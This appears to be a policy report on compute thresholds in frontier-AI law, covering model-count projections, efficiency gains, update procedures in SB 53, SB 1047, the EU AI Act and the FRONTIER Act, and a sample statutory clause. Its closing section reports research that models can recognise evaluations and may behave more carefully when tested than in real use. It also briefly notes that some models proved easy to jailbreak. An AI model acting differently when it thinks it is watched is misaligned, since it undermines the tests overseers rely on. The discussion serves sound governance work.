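The first model that the research group Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection falls to 61 if investment levels off, and rises to 528 if investors put about $1 trillion into the largest computing cluster and more companies compete near the frontier.

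These figures probably understate how many models a law would cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a main training run, but a statute might count them separately. Epoch also includes only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. This exclusion matters little near the frontier, but of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, only 156 were notable.

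In another 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning gave a 90% range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's 10^25. Epoch's median projection implies about 120 models above 10^26 by then, if the number grows by a steady percentage each year between 2027 and 2030, so the two forecasts roughly agree.

The counts rise because developers are spending more and each dollar buys more compute. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost just under $10 million in 2030. Meanwhile, the largest models move further above the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest when it was written. Those had already passed 10^26, so a model that barely crosses the threshold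 in 2030 would use less than a thousandth as much compute as the largest.

As chips get cheaper, the law starts to cover companies that can less easily afford compliance staff, and the regulator has more reports to read, even though a model of a given size is no more dangerous than before. The revenue test in the state laws doesn't stop the number of covered models from growing. Raising the threshold would stop that growth, but it would also exempt models as risky as those the law used to cover.

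### The same capability needs less compute

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C₀ FLOP will take C₀/g^t FLOP after t years. The table starts with a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed three years later | Cost at 2024 prices | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
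|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $2.6 million | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 | 1.3 years |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | $17,000 | 10 months |

The 3-fold rate has the best support. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Their 95% range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that put the halving time at nine months, or 2.5-fold a year.

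Those studies mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning and similar methods can add as much capability as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If gains of that size arrived over three years of otherwise 3-fold yearly progress, the combined rate would be between 5-fold and 8-fold a year. The 6-fold row is plausible, but it depends on a guess about when those gains arrive. The 16-fold rate, at which the compute needed for a given capability halves every three months, is best treated as a stress test.

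After three years, the 3-fold and 16-fold annual rates give results that differ by a factor of about 150. A legislature could write a steady decline in the threshold into the statute, but it would have to choose a rate, and the gap between plausible rates is about as wide as the uncertainty assumed for the compute threshold in the delegation example.

The right threshold may also fall more slowly than the table suggests. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a regulator should lower the threshold. If models at the 2023 level turn out to be fairly harmless, or if defenders gain more from them than attackers do, the law can stop covering them and could even raise the threshold.

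If that level is dangerous, the threshold could be lowered, but it would then cover many models less capable than those the legislature had in mind, because not every developer uses the best methods. Lowering it to match a 6-fold yearly gain would have brought it to 4.6 × 10^23 by 2026, and by Epoch's count, hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 a year earlier. The regulator would need some other way to separate the less capable models from the ones the law was meant to cover.

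### What training compute leaves out

A developer can improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra compute could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. The paper cites a case in which performance kept improving as inference compute rose 10,000-fold. But an older model such as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of a 100,000-fold increase.

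Adding inference compute to the training total wouldn't help. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the sample model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. Producing 10,000 times as many tokens would take 8 × 10^18 FLOP, still less than a ten-millionth of its training compute. Adding up every answer for every user would give a much larger number, but it would measure how much the model is used.

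*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one. The lower threshold would need to apply only to systems built to use a lot of inference compute, or it would replace the higher one. Regulators would then have to define those systems, which is harder than counting operations.

Distillation also escapes any threshold that counts only the compute used in a model's own training. Casper and colleagues' method would count the teacher's compute if the developer trained the teacher itself. But they exempt free, openly available resources, except perhaps recent ones the developer released itself. A company could therefore distill another company's open model without counting the teacher's compute. Maldonado lists other ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's ability, such as pruning, which removes parameters. New York's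 original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments dropped them and adopted California's wording.

Fine-tuning can change what a model does using a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the company that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that trained it. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a second threshold, under which fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. That is nearly a third of the compute in the sample model's main run, so most fine-tuning would have stayed well below it.

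Outsiders also can't check many of the totals. For 2023, Epoch AI's data set had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have mostly not published the parameter and token counts that the formula needs. To identify models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI has looked for ones whose test scores matched those of models known to be above it. As algorithms improve, more models will reach those scores with less compute, so this method will wrongly place more models above the threshold.

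A regulator can demand the figures, but it would still depend largely on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that cloud companies' billing records could already help verify those reports. But these records don't cover a developer's own data centers, and if a developer splits a training run among several providers, each provider's records show only part of it. Tamper-resistant counters on the chips would give a more complete count, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

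### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defense

Hooker concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know where to set the threshold. Harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data already occur in models far below it. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

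Her most striking evidence is that small models now often beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of data, and Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth as much compute, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The comparison still shows that better methods can overcome a fivefold compute disadvantage, but it doesn't show a small model overtaking the frontier, since both were well below 10^25 FLOP. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to this kind of argument that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

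Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They therefore argue that a threshold should only be a first filter. A model that crosses it should come to the regulator's attention and undergo testing, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. A developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. They would regulate harms such as discrimination and copyright infringement separately, regardless of a model's training compute.

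This defense works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. If a developer that crosses the threshold only has to send a notice and run some tests, a false alarm is a small burden. In Illinois, however, large developers that cross it must also undergo a yearly independent audit, so a mistake is a larger burden. Heim and Koessler themselves argue that crude measures should trigger light requirements and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

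The defense is weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never gets the later tests that could correct the mistake. The EU AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models.

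### Other ways to decide who is covered

A law can apply to companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for this "entity-based" approach, which would cover developers that spend heavily on AI research and development. A spending test would last longer than a training threshold because a company that shifts its budget from training to inference or distillation is still spending it. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide whether two similar versions are one model. But the test would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and large companies could argue over which spending counts as AI research.

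Revenue is easier to audit, but less closely related to risk. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sold anything, while a large retailer might meet a revenue test after training one modest model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size for this reason, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were fairly small by some of them, such as number of employees. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. This spares the retailer, but a start-up without revenue also escapes those duties.

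As hardware gets cheaper, a fixed sum buys more compute each year, so a training-cost threshold covers fewer companies than a fixed FLOP threshold would. The cost of reaching a given capability also falls faster than the compute required. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, that cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. A capability that cost $100 million would cost about $1.4 million three years later. New York removed a $100 million compute-cost test from the RAISE Act in 2026.

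Casper and colleagues still recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, with the law applying to a developer that crosses either one. Data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot. A developer that switches from one kind of data to the other to stay below one threshold may therefore cross the other threshold.

Measured capability is closest to what the law is meant to control. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition could outlast large changes in algorithms, because it would cover any model that can help build a weapon, however the developer trained it. But the tests need replacing as models reach the top scores, and a developer can't run them before training the model.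 Heim and Koessler raise similar objections to "effective compute", which is raw compute adjusted for algorithmic progress, because the adjustment depends on which performance test a regulator uses.

Lawmakers who define covered models by capability also have to choose between a fixed level and a moving one. The EU AI Act refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which keeps the number of covered models small as the frontier advances. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may no longer meet the definition because dozens of models are better. A fixed level would keep it covered, along with every later model that could do the same.

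| Criterion | Known before training? | What happens if nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Covers more ordinary models and misses more efficient ones |
| Training cost | Mostly | Misses a given capability sooner than a compute threshold does |
| Company revenue | Yes | Inflation slowly brings in smaller companies |
| Company spending on AI | Yes | Changes slowly, but misses cheap models from small developers |
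| Fixed level of capability | No | Keeps its meaning until the tests stop working |
| Capability compared with the frontier | No | Stays selective, but releases older dangerous models |

A drafter can combine these criteria so that they don't all fail at the same time. Developers could be required to notify the regulator before training if either their compute or their spending passed a threshold. The safeguards required for a finished model would then depend on a fixed level of capability, and the regulator could designate any model that reached that level with less compute. A small developer below both thresholds would still go unnoticed until it had trained its model, and if it had published the weights by then, the regulator could not recall the copies.

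## Choosing how the compute threshold is updated

Any compute threshold in a statute will need updating, whatever other tests it is combined with, because the largest models keep growing while a given capability takes less compute each year. Most American drafts start at 10^26 operations, but they differ on who may change that figure, in which direction, and what happens if nobody acts.

### Leaving the number to the legislature

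Under SB 53, only California's legislature can change the figure. Section 22757.14 of the State of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the legislature should change the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The department has to take five things into account:

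- thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as that suits the purposes of California's law
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- whether developers can tell, before they train or deploy a model, that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

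The last three mostly favor a compute test over a capability test, although outsiders can't verify compute totals that developers keep secret. The list doesn't mention algorithmic efficiency, but the department could still consider it because the definitions must reflect "technological developments". But under the section, the definition of a frontier model is also meant to cover models at the frontier of AI development, and that frontier keeps moving up. A department that followed this aim closely would recommend a higher threshold as models grew, even if a model trained with 10^26 operations remained as dangerous as before.

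So far the California Department of Technology has only consulted. It took comments through an online form until 1 June 2026 and planned information sessions on how to submit them. In August 2026, the State of California's page for tracking the filings, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed due dates up to 2039 but no report.

Even a prompt recommendation would take time to change the law. If the department reports on 1 January 2027, the legislature could pass a bill by that September, and an ordinary California statute would take effect the following January. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds over that year.

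An earlier version of SB 53 had a faster procedure that let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed this power before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, along with raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Companies that dislike a law have reason to prefer an adviser to a regulator, because an adviser can't change the law without a majority vote in the legislature. The disadvantage for companies is that the department also can't exempt smaller ones as cheaper chips bring them over the threshold.

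The definition of a frontier developer needs updating as well as the number. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service and has to count the compute that Alibaba used, it might become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to find out whether it has, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed the total. If Airbnb doesn't have to count that compute, a company could turn someone else's open model into a product close to the frontier and have few duties under SB 53. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. He describes the department as able to update the definition, but the statute only lets it recommend changes.

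On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and limits on AI that designs its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If the legislature attached such duties to SB 53's existing definition, companies near the threshold would have much more reason to contest it than they do now, when crossing it means publishing a transparency report.

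A federal bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would also keep the legislature in control. The Secretary of Energy could propose a replacement for the 10^26 definition, but the replacement would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and go to the president like an ordinary bill, so the procedure would save Congress little work beyond drafting the new definition.

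### Letting an agency set the number

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have given an agency much more power, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The threshold would have started at 10^26 operations. The state's Government Operations Agency would have set a new figure by 1 January 2027 and revisited it every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figure would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation.

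However, a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency couldn't change that amount, which the bill linked to inflation from 2026. Suppose that $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations in 2024, that compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, and that inflation is 3%. By 2030 the minimum cost would be about $116 million, enough to buy about 8.4 × 10^26 operations. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 or 10^24 would then cover no additional models, and raising it would have an effect only above about 8.4 × 10^26.

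The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024, by contrast, would have covered smaller models as algorithms improved, without an agency having to update it. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that this kept the law from missing efficient models, while the final version avoided covering cheap ones. But Epoch AI estimates that no developer released a model above 10^26 operations in 2024, so later developers would have had no released model from that year to compare theirs with.

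President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Commerce wider discretion than SB 1047 gave California's agency, because the department could choose the technical conditions as well as the number. Until it set them, an interim threshold of 10^26 operations applied, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A legislature should choose an interim figure as carefully as one it expects to keep, since this one was the only general threshold the order had, and California, New York, Illinois and South Korea later adopted the same number.

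The department's pace was not unusual. An American agency normally has to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. When Congress gives an agency a particular power, it can shorten these steps or set a deadline, but it also has to word the power clearly enough to survive a court challenge.

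Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, a binding measure that it makes under a power in the legislation. It can raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is usually a reason to raise it.

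The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. So unlike the Energy Secretary's proposals, the Commission's take effect unless legislators object. The Commission hadn't used this power by July 2025, when its guidelines for providers kept the threshold at 10^25. A year later, a law postponed the duties for high-risk systems but didn't change those for general-purpose models.

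South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the cabinet can amend without a vote in the National Assembly. This allows quick updates, but it also lets the government of the day decide how many developers the safety duties cover.

### A regulator that can only raise it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would let the regulator raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Under section 3(f), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold of 10^26, as well as the revenue and spending thresholds for heavier duties. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons.

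The Under Secretary lacks the power to set some thresholds that the criteria could require. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out those that don't, taking account of algorithmic efficiency among other things. If government testers found in 2029 that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help build a biological weapon, the criteria would require a threshold below 2 × 10^25, but the Under Secretary would have no power to set one that low.

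Nor could a state easily fill the gap. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. (Trahan has since started reworking it to override only less stringent state laws.)

An increase-only rule reassures small developers that the law will not expand to cover them, much as the cost floor in SB 1047 did. But a legislature that expects its regulator to be lenient also needs a limit on how high the threshold can go, and the FRONTIER Act has none. An Under Secretary who wanted to exempt nearly every developer could propose a threshold of 10^28, and opponents would have to persuade a court that the proposal ignored the statutory criteria.

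New regulations under section 3(f) would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Companies need such notice when a law starts to cover them, but this threshold can't fall, so changing it would never bring in anyone new. For companies, the wait would only delay relief from the law, though it would give critics time to sue.

The bill also has a small drafting fault. Section 3(f) refers to the definitions by letter, such as "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers them. A court would probably read (l), the twelfth letter, as the twelfth definition, "frontier model". The ambiguity is still a concern because this clause lets an official change the law's reach.

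Its tests for heavier duties are more useful to copy. A "large" developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the past 36 months. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in that spending. The low revenue threshold for large developers would cover most start-ups that train frontier models, but not one that had spent $2 billion and earned nothing.

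ARI's blueprint would let the regulator raise or lower the threshold. The blueprint covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and adjust it as compute becomes a worse guide to capability. It would eventually replace the figure with a definition based on capabilities, with help from the federal testing body. ARI wants the figure adjusted because efficient models may come to match today's frontier models, which would justify lowering it. But its stated goal is to keep coverage on "the frontier itself", which would justify raising it, so the regulator could defend almost any decision.

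### Automatic formulas

A legislature can have a threshold updated without giving anyone discretion by writing a formula into the law. This has worked in US merger law. Companies have to notify the government before large mergers, and a 1976 statute set the threshold for most of them at $15 million. It stayed there for more than two decades, while inflation brought smaller and smaller deals under the requirement. In 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments in line with gross national product. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The Federal Trade Commission calculates and publishes each new figure, with little dispute.

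This works because government statisticians measure national output anyway, and no company planning a merger can change the figure. AI has no equivalent measure. If the threshold were one tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, it would depend on a number that a single company controls and may keep secret. For example, if the largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. A developer that then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and exempt most of its competitors from the law, although their models would be no safer.

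A percentile rule, like the one Hooker proposed, depends less on a single company, but someone has to decide which models to count. In 2025, a rule covering the top 10% of models above 10^23 FLOP would have applied to about 32 models using Epoch AI's full count, but only 16 if it counted just the notable models. A large developer could also release many small models to lower the compute cutoff for the top 10%, which would bring smaller competitors under the law.

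The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The threshold would in effect have risen whenever a developer released the weights of a strong enough model. This is sensible for export controls, because stopping a foreign buyer from getting a model achieves little when a better one is free to download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

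The same formula would be a mistake in a safety law. If someone published the weights of a model that could help build a weapon, the law would no longer cover any less capable closed model, just when the public had the most reason to want those models tested. A foreign developer could also exempt American companies from American law by publishing a model.

### Four rules from 2023 to 2026

The choice of rule matters a great deal within a few years. Three of the rules in the table start at 10^26 FLOP in 2023, when Executive Order 14110 adopted that figure. The fourth keeps the threshold at one tenth of the largest published estimate of any model's training compute.

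| Rule | Threshold in 2023 | Threshold in 2026 | What it covers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | About 30 notable models by the end of the year, on Epoch AI's projection |
| Raised 5-fold a year, with the growth of the largest models | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^28 | No model with a published estimate |
| Lowered 3-fold a year, with algorithmic efficiency | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | More models than the EU's 10^25 threshold |
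| One tenth of the largest published estimate | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest |

By 2026, the thresholds in the second and third rows are 10^26 × 5³ and 10^26 ÷ 3³ operations. The ratio between them grows 15-fold each year, reaching 3,375 in 2026. At the 2024 rental price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, training a model would cost $8.75 billion at the higher threshold and $2.6 million at the lower one.

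The last row uses the largest compute estimate published as of September 2025, about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Developers have released stronger models since then without publishing their compute. If one of them used five times as much as Grok 4, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^26, but the regulator wouldn't know that.

The 5-fold rule fails mostly because its starting threshold was too high. The largest model in 2023, GPT-4, used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the executive order's threshold was five times that. An index that follows growth in the largest models' compute preserves that ratio. Even if the rule had used the actual increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4, about 25-fold, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, still five times the largest estimate for any model. A legislature that wants an index should first check that the starting threshold covers the models it intends to regulate.

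The 3-fold rule has a similar problem with its start date. It keeps covering models as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2023 would have been, but nobody had trained such a model then, so nobody had checked whether it was dangerous. The first model trained with that much compute appeared in February 2025. If the yearly reductions had started then, the threshold in early 2026 would be about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, nine times the one in the table.

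Which of the four rules is right depends on the law's aim. If a legislature wants to supervise a few companies at the frontier, the threshold has to rise as their models grow. If it wants to cover every model that can do a certain kind of damage, the threshold has to fall as developers learn to build such models with less compute. In either case, a fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

One argument for supervising only a few companies is practical, because a regulator with fifty staff can examine five developers closely but not two hundred. New capabilities also usually appear first in the largest models. The argument for tying the threshold to a constant level of capability is that a biological weapon does the same harm whether or not the model that helped build it was the best of its year. Smaller developers may also take fewer precautions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out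 that DeepSeek's then-latest models fell below SB 53's threshold, although government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A single number can't both follow capability and limit expensive duties to a few large companies, but a statute can use two tests. A compute threshold that follows capability can determine which models developers must report and test, and a spending test can determine which companies have the expensive duties, such as yearly audits.

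### The supercomputer limits

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts how American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s relied on a threshold that officials had to keep changing. The threshold was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, a company needed a license to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan. For civilian buyers, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS.

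After American computers were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress tightened the procedure. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, whoever the buyer was. The president could raise the threshold, but the new level would take effect only 180 days after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

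Ordinary computers soon passed the limit. In July 1999 President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS, but the waiting period delayed it until early 2000. Meanwhile Apple began selling the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS, and ran advertisements boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. More increases followed every few months. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in 2000, and by early 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1998 figure.

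An increase of that size over four years is about 3.1-fold a year. If the right limit rose at that pace, a limit that was correct when announced would have been too low by a factor of about 1.75 after 180 days. Officials could have set a higher limit in anticipation, but then they would have had to tell Congress that they were allowing sales of machines they still considered sensitive.

Changing the limit faster wouldn't have made the controls effective, because MTOPS measured the theoretical speed of a single machine, and engineers had learned to link many cheap machines into a cluster. A hundred desktop computers at 1,500 MTOPS each were below the 2,000 limit, but together they had a theoretical speed of 150,000. Government auditors concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly for this reason. The Commerce Department didn't replace MTOPS until 2006, when it adopted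 a measure called adjusted peak performance.

The comparison with AI isn't exact. Exporters wanted the limit raised because they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and a safety law that requires tests and reports doesn't block sales in the same way. Almost all the pressure on officials was also to raise the limit, whereas falling compute requirements give an AI regulator good reasons to lower its threshold. But inference compute and distillation could make training compute a less reliable measure, as clusters did with MTOPS. SB 1047 would have let its agency change only the number, so a new measure would have needed a new statute.

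### A sample clause

A clause that avoids these faults might read:

> (a) The regulator shall set the compute threshold so that it covers foundation models that could contribute materially to catastrophic harm, whether or not they are among the most advanced.
>
> (b) The threshold is 10^26 FLOP until the regulator changes it. It shall not exceed 10^27 FLOP or fall below 10^24 FLOP.
>
> (c) At each scheduled review, the regulator shall raise, lower or keep the threshold. It shall publish its reasons and the results of tests on models just above and just below the threshold.
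>
> (d) If the regulator misses the deadline for a decision, the threshold falls by half, but not below the limit in (b).
>
> (e) A change takes effect 90 days after publication. A higher threshold does not exempt any model that has exceeded a capability threshold.
>
> (f) The regulator shall make rules for counting compute, including compute that others used to train a model the developer builds on.
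>
> (g) The regulator may replace FLOP with another measure that better serves the purpose in (a). The new measure must cover every foundation model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP.
>
> (h) The regulator may designate a model below the threshold if tests show that it has exceeded a capability threshold.
>
> (i) The audit duties apply only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. This amount rises each year with inflation.

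Part (a) sets constant capability as the aim, so the regulator can't raise the threshold just because the largest models have grown. It could still do so if tests showed that models near 10^26 FLOP were harmless.

The upper limit in part (b) protects the public from a lenient regulator, and the lower limit protects universities and start-ups from an aggressive one. The upper limit is ten times the starting figure, whereas the best ceiling in the earlier delegation example was about 21 times the legislature's guess. It is lower here because a threshold that is too high does more damage than one that is too low. A training run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000 at 2024 prices, which many small companies can afford.

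Both limits will become outdated, the lower one sooner. If the regulator lowered the threshold 3-fold each year, it would reach the lower limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. After that, the regulator would have to rely on part (h) to cover more efficient models. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP, the upper limit, cost about $700 million in 2024, but if compute per dollar keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same run will cost about $26 million in 2034. Developers spending that much on a run would then have to report and test their models, even if the regulator thought it pointless, until the legislature raised the limit.

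The tests in part (c) include models below the threshold because a compute threshold can wrongly leave some of them out. The regulator can download open-weight models and test them itself. To test closed models, it would need the power to request access, which the statute should grant separately.

Part (d) halves the threshold if the regulator doesn't decide on time, which gives developers just below the threshold a reason to press for a decision. Under the fallback in SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in force, so a company that benefited from it would have gained from every month of delay. If reviews are at least a year apart, halving is also a smaller cut than the threefold yearly reduction that efficiency gains would suggest. The disadvantage is that a regulator too short of staff to finish its review would then have more developers to supervise.

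The 90 days in part (e) give developers time to prepare when the threshold falls. That is half the waiting period in the supercomputer case, so that a change is less out of date when it takes effect. The second sentence of part (e) stops an increase in the threshold from exempting a model that tests have already shown to be dangerous.

Part (f) would let the regulator decide Curl's Airbnb question without a new statute. The regulator could require companies to count the original developer's compute, and part (i) would still exempt a company from audits if it only fine-tunes a model for customer service. But Airbnb would have to file reports, so the regulator might reasonably exempt light fine-tuning that adds no dangerous capability.

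Part (g) lets the regulator replace the measure, which is the broadest power in the clause and the easiest to abuse. Without the second sentence of (g), the regulator could escape the upper limit by changing the unit. Even with that sentence, a new measure could exempt every model between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, including some that the old threshold covered. A cautious legislature could require its own approval for a new measure while letting the regulator change the number alone.

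Part (h) is similar to the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. It applies too late to control how a developer trains a model, but it can bring an efficient model under the law before the next review.

The spending test in part (i) keeps the number of audited companies small. It doesn't depend on revenue, so a company that had spent $2 billion before selling anything would still face audits. A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by moving work to a partner, so the statute would need to count affiliates, as the FRONTIER Act does.

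## Dividing evaluation requirements between statute and technical rules

Once a compute threshold determines which models a developer must test, the legislature has to decide how much detail about the tests to put in the statute. A duty to test can stay the same for decades, but individual tests have recently become useless within a year or so.

### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, part of an update addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer be used to distinguish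 strong models, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, failed as a benchmark because of its own flaws. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. In February 2026, it reported that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed checks that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

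The testing organization METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It had already estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognizes a test could pass and then be less careful in real use. Testers can respond by keeping their tasks secret and changing them often, which is hard to do if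 the tasks are written into a statute, because statutes are public and change slowly.

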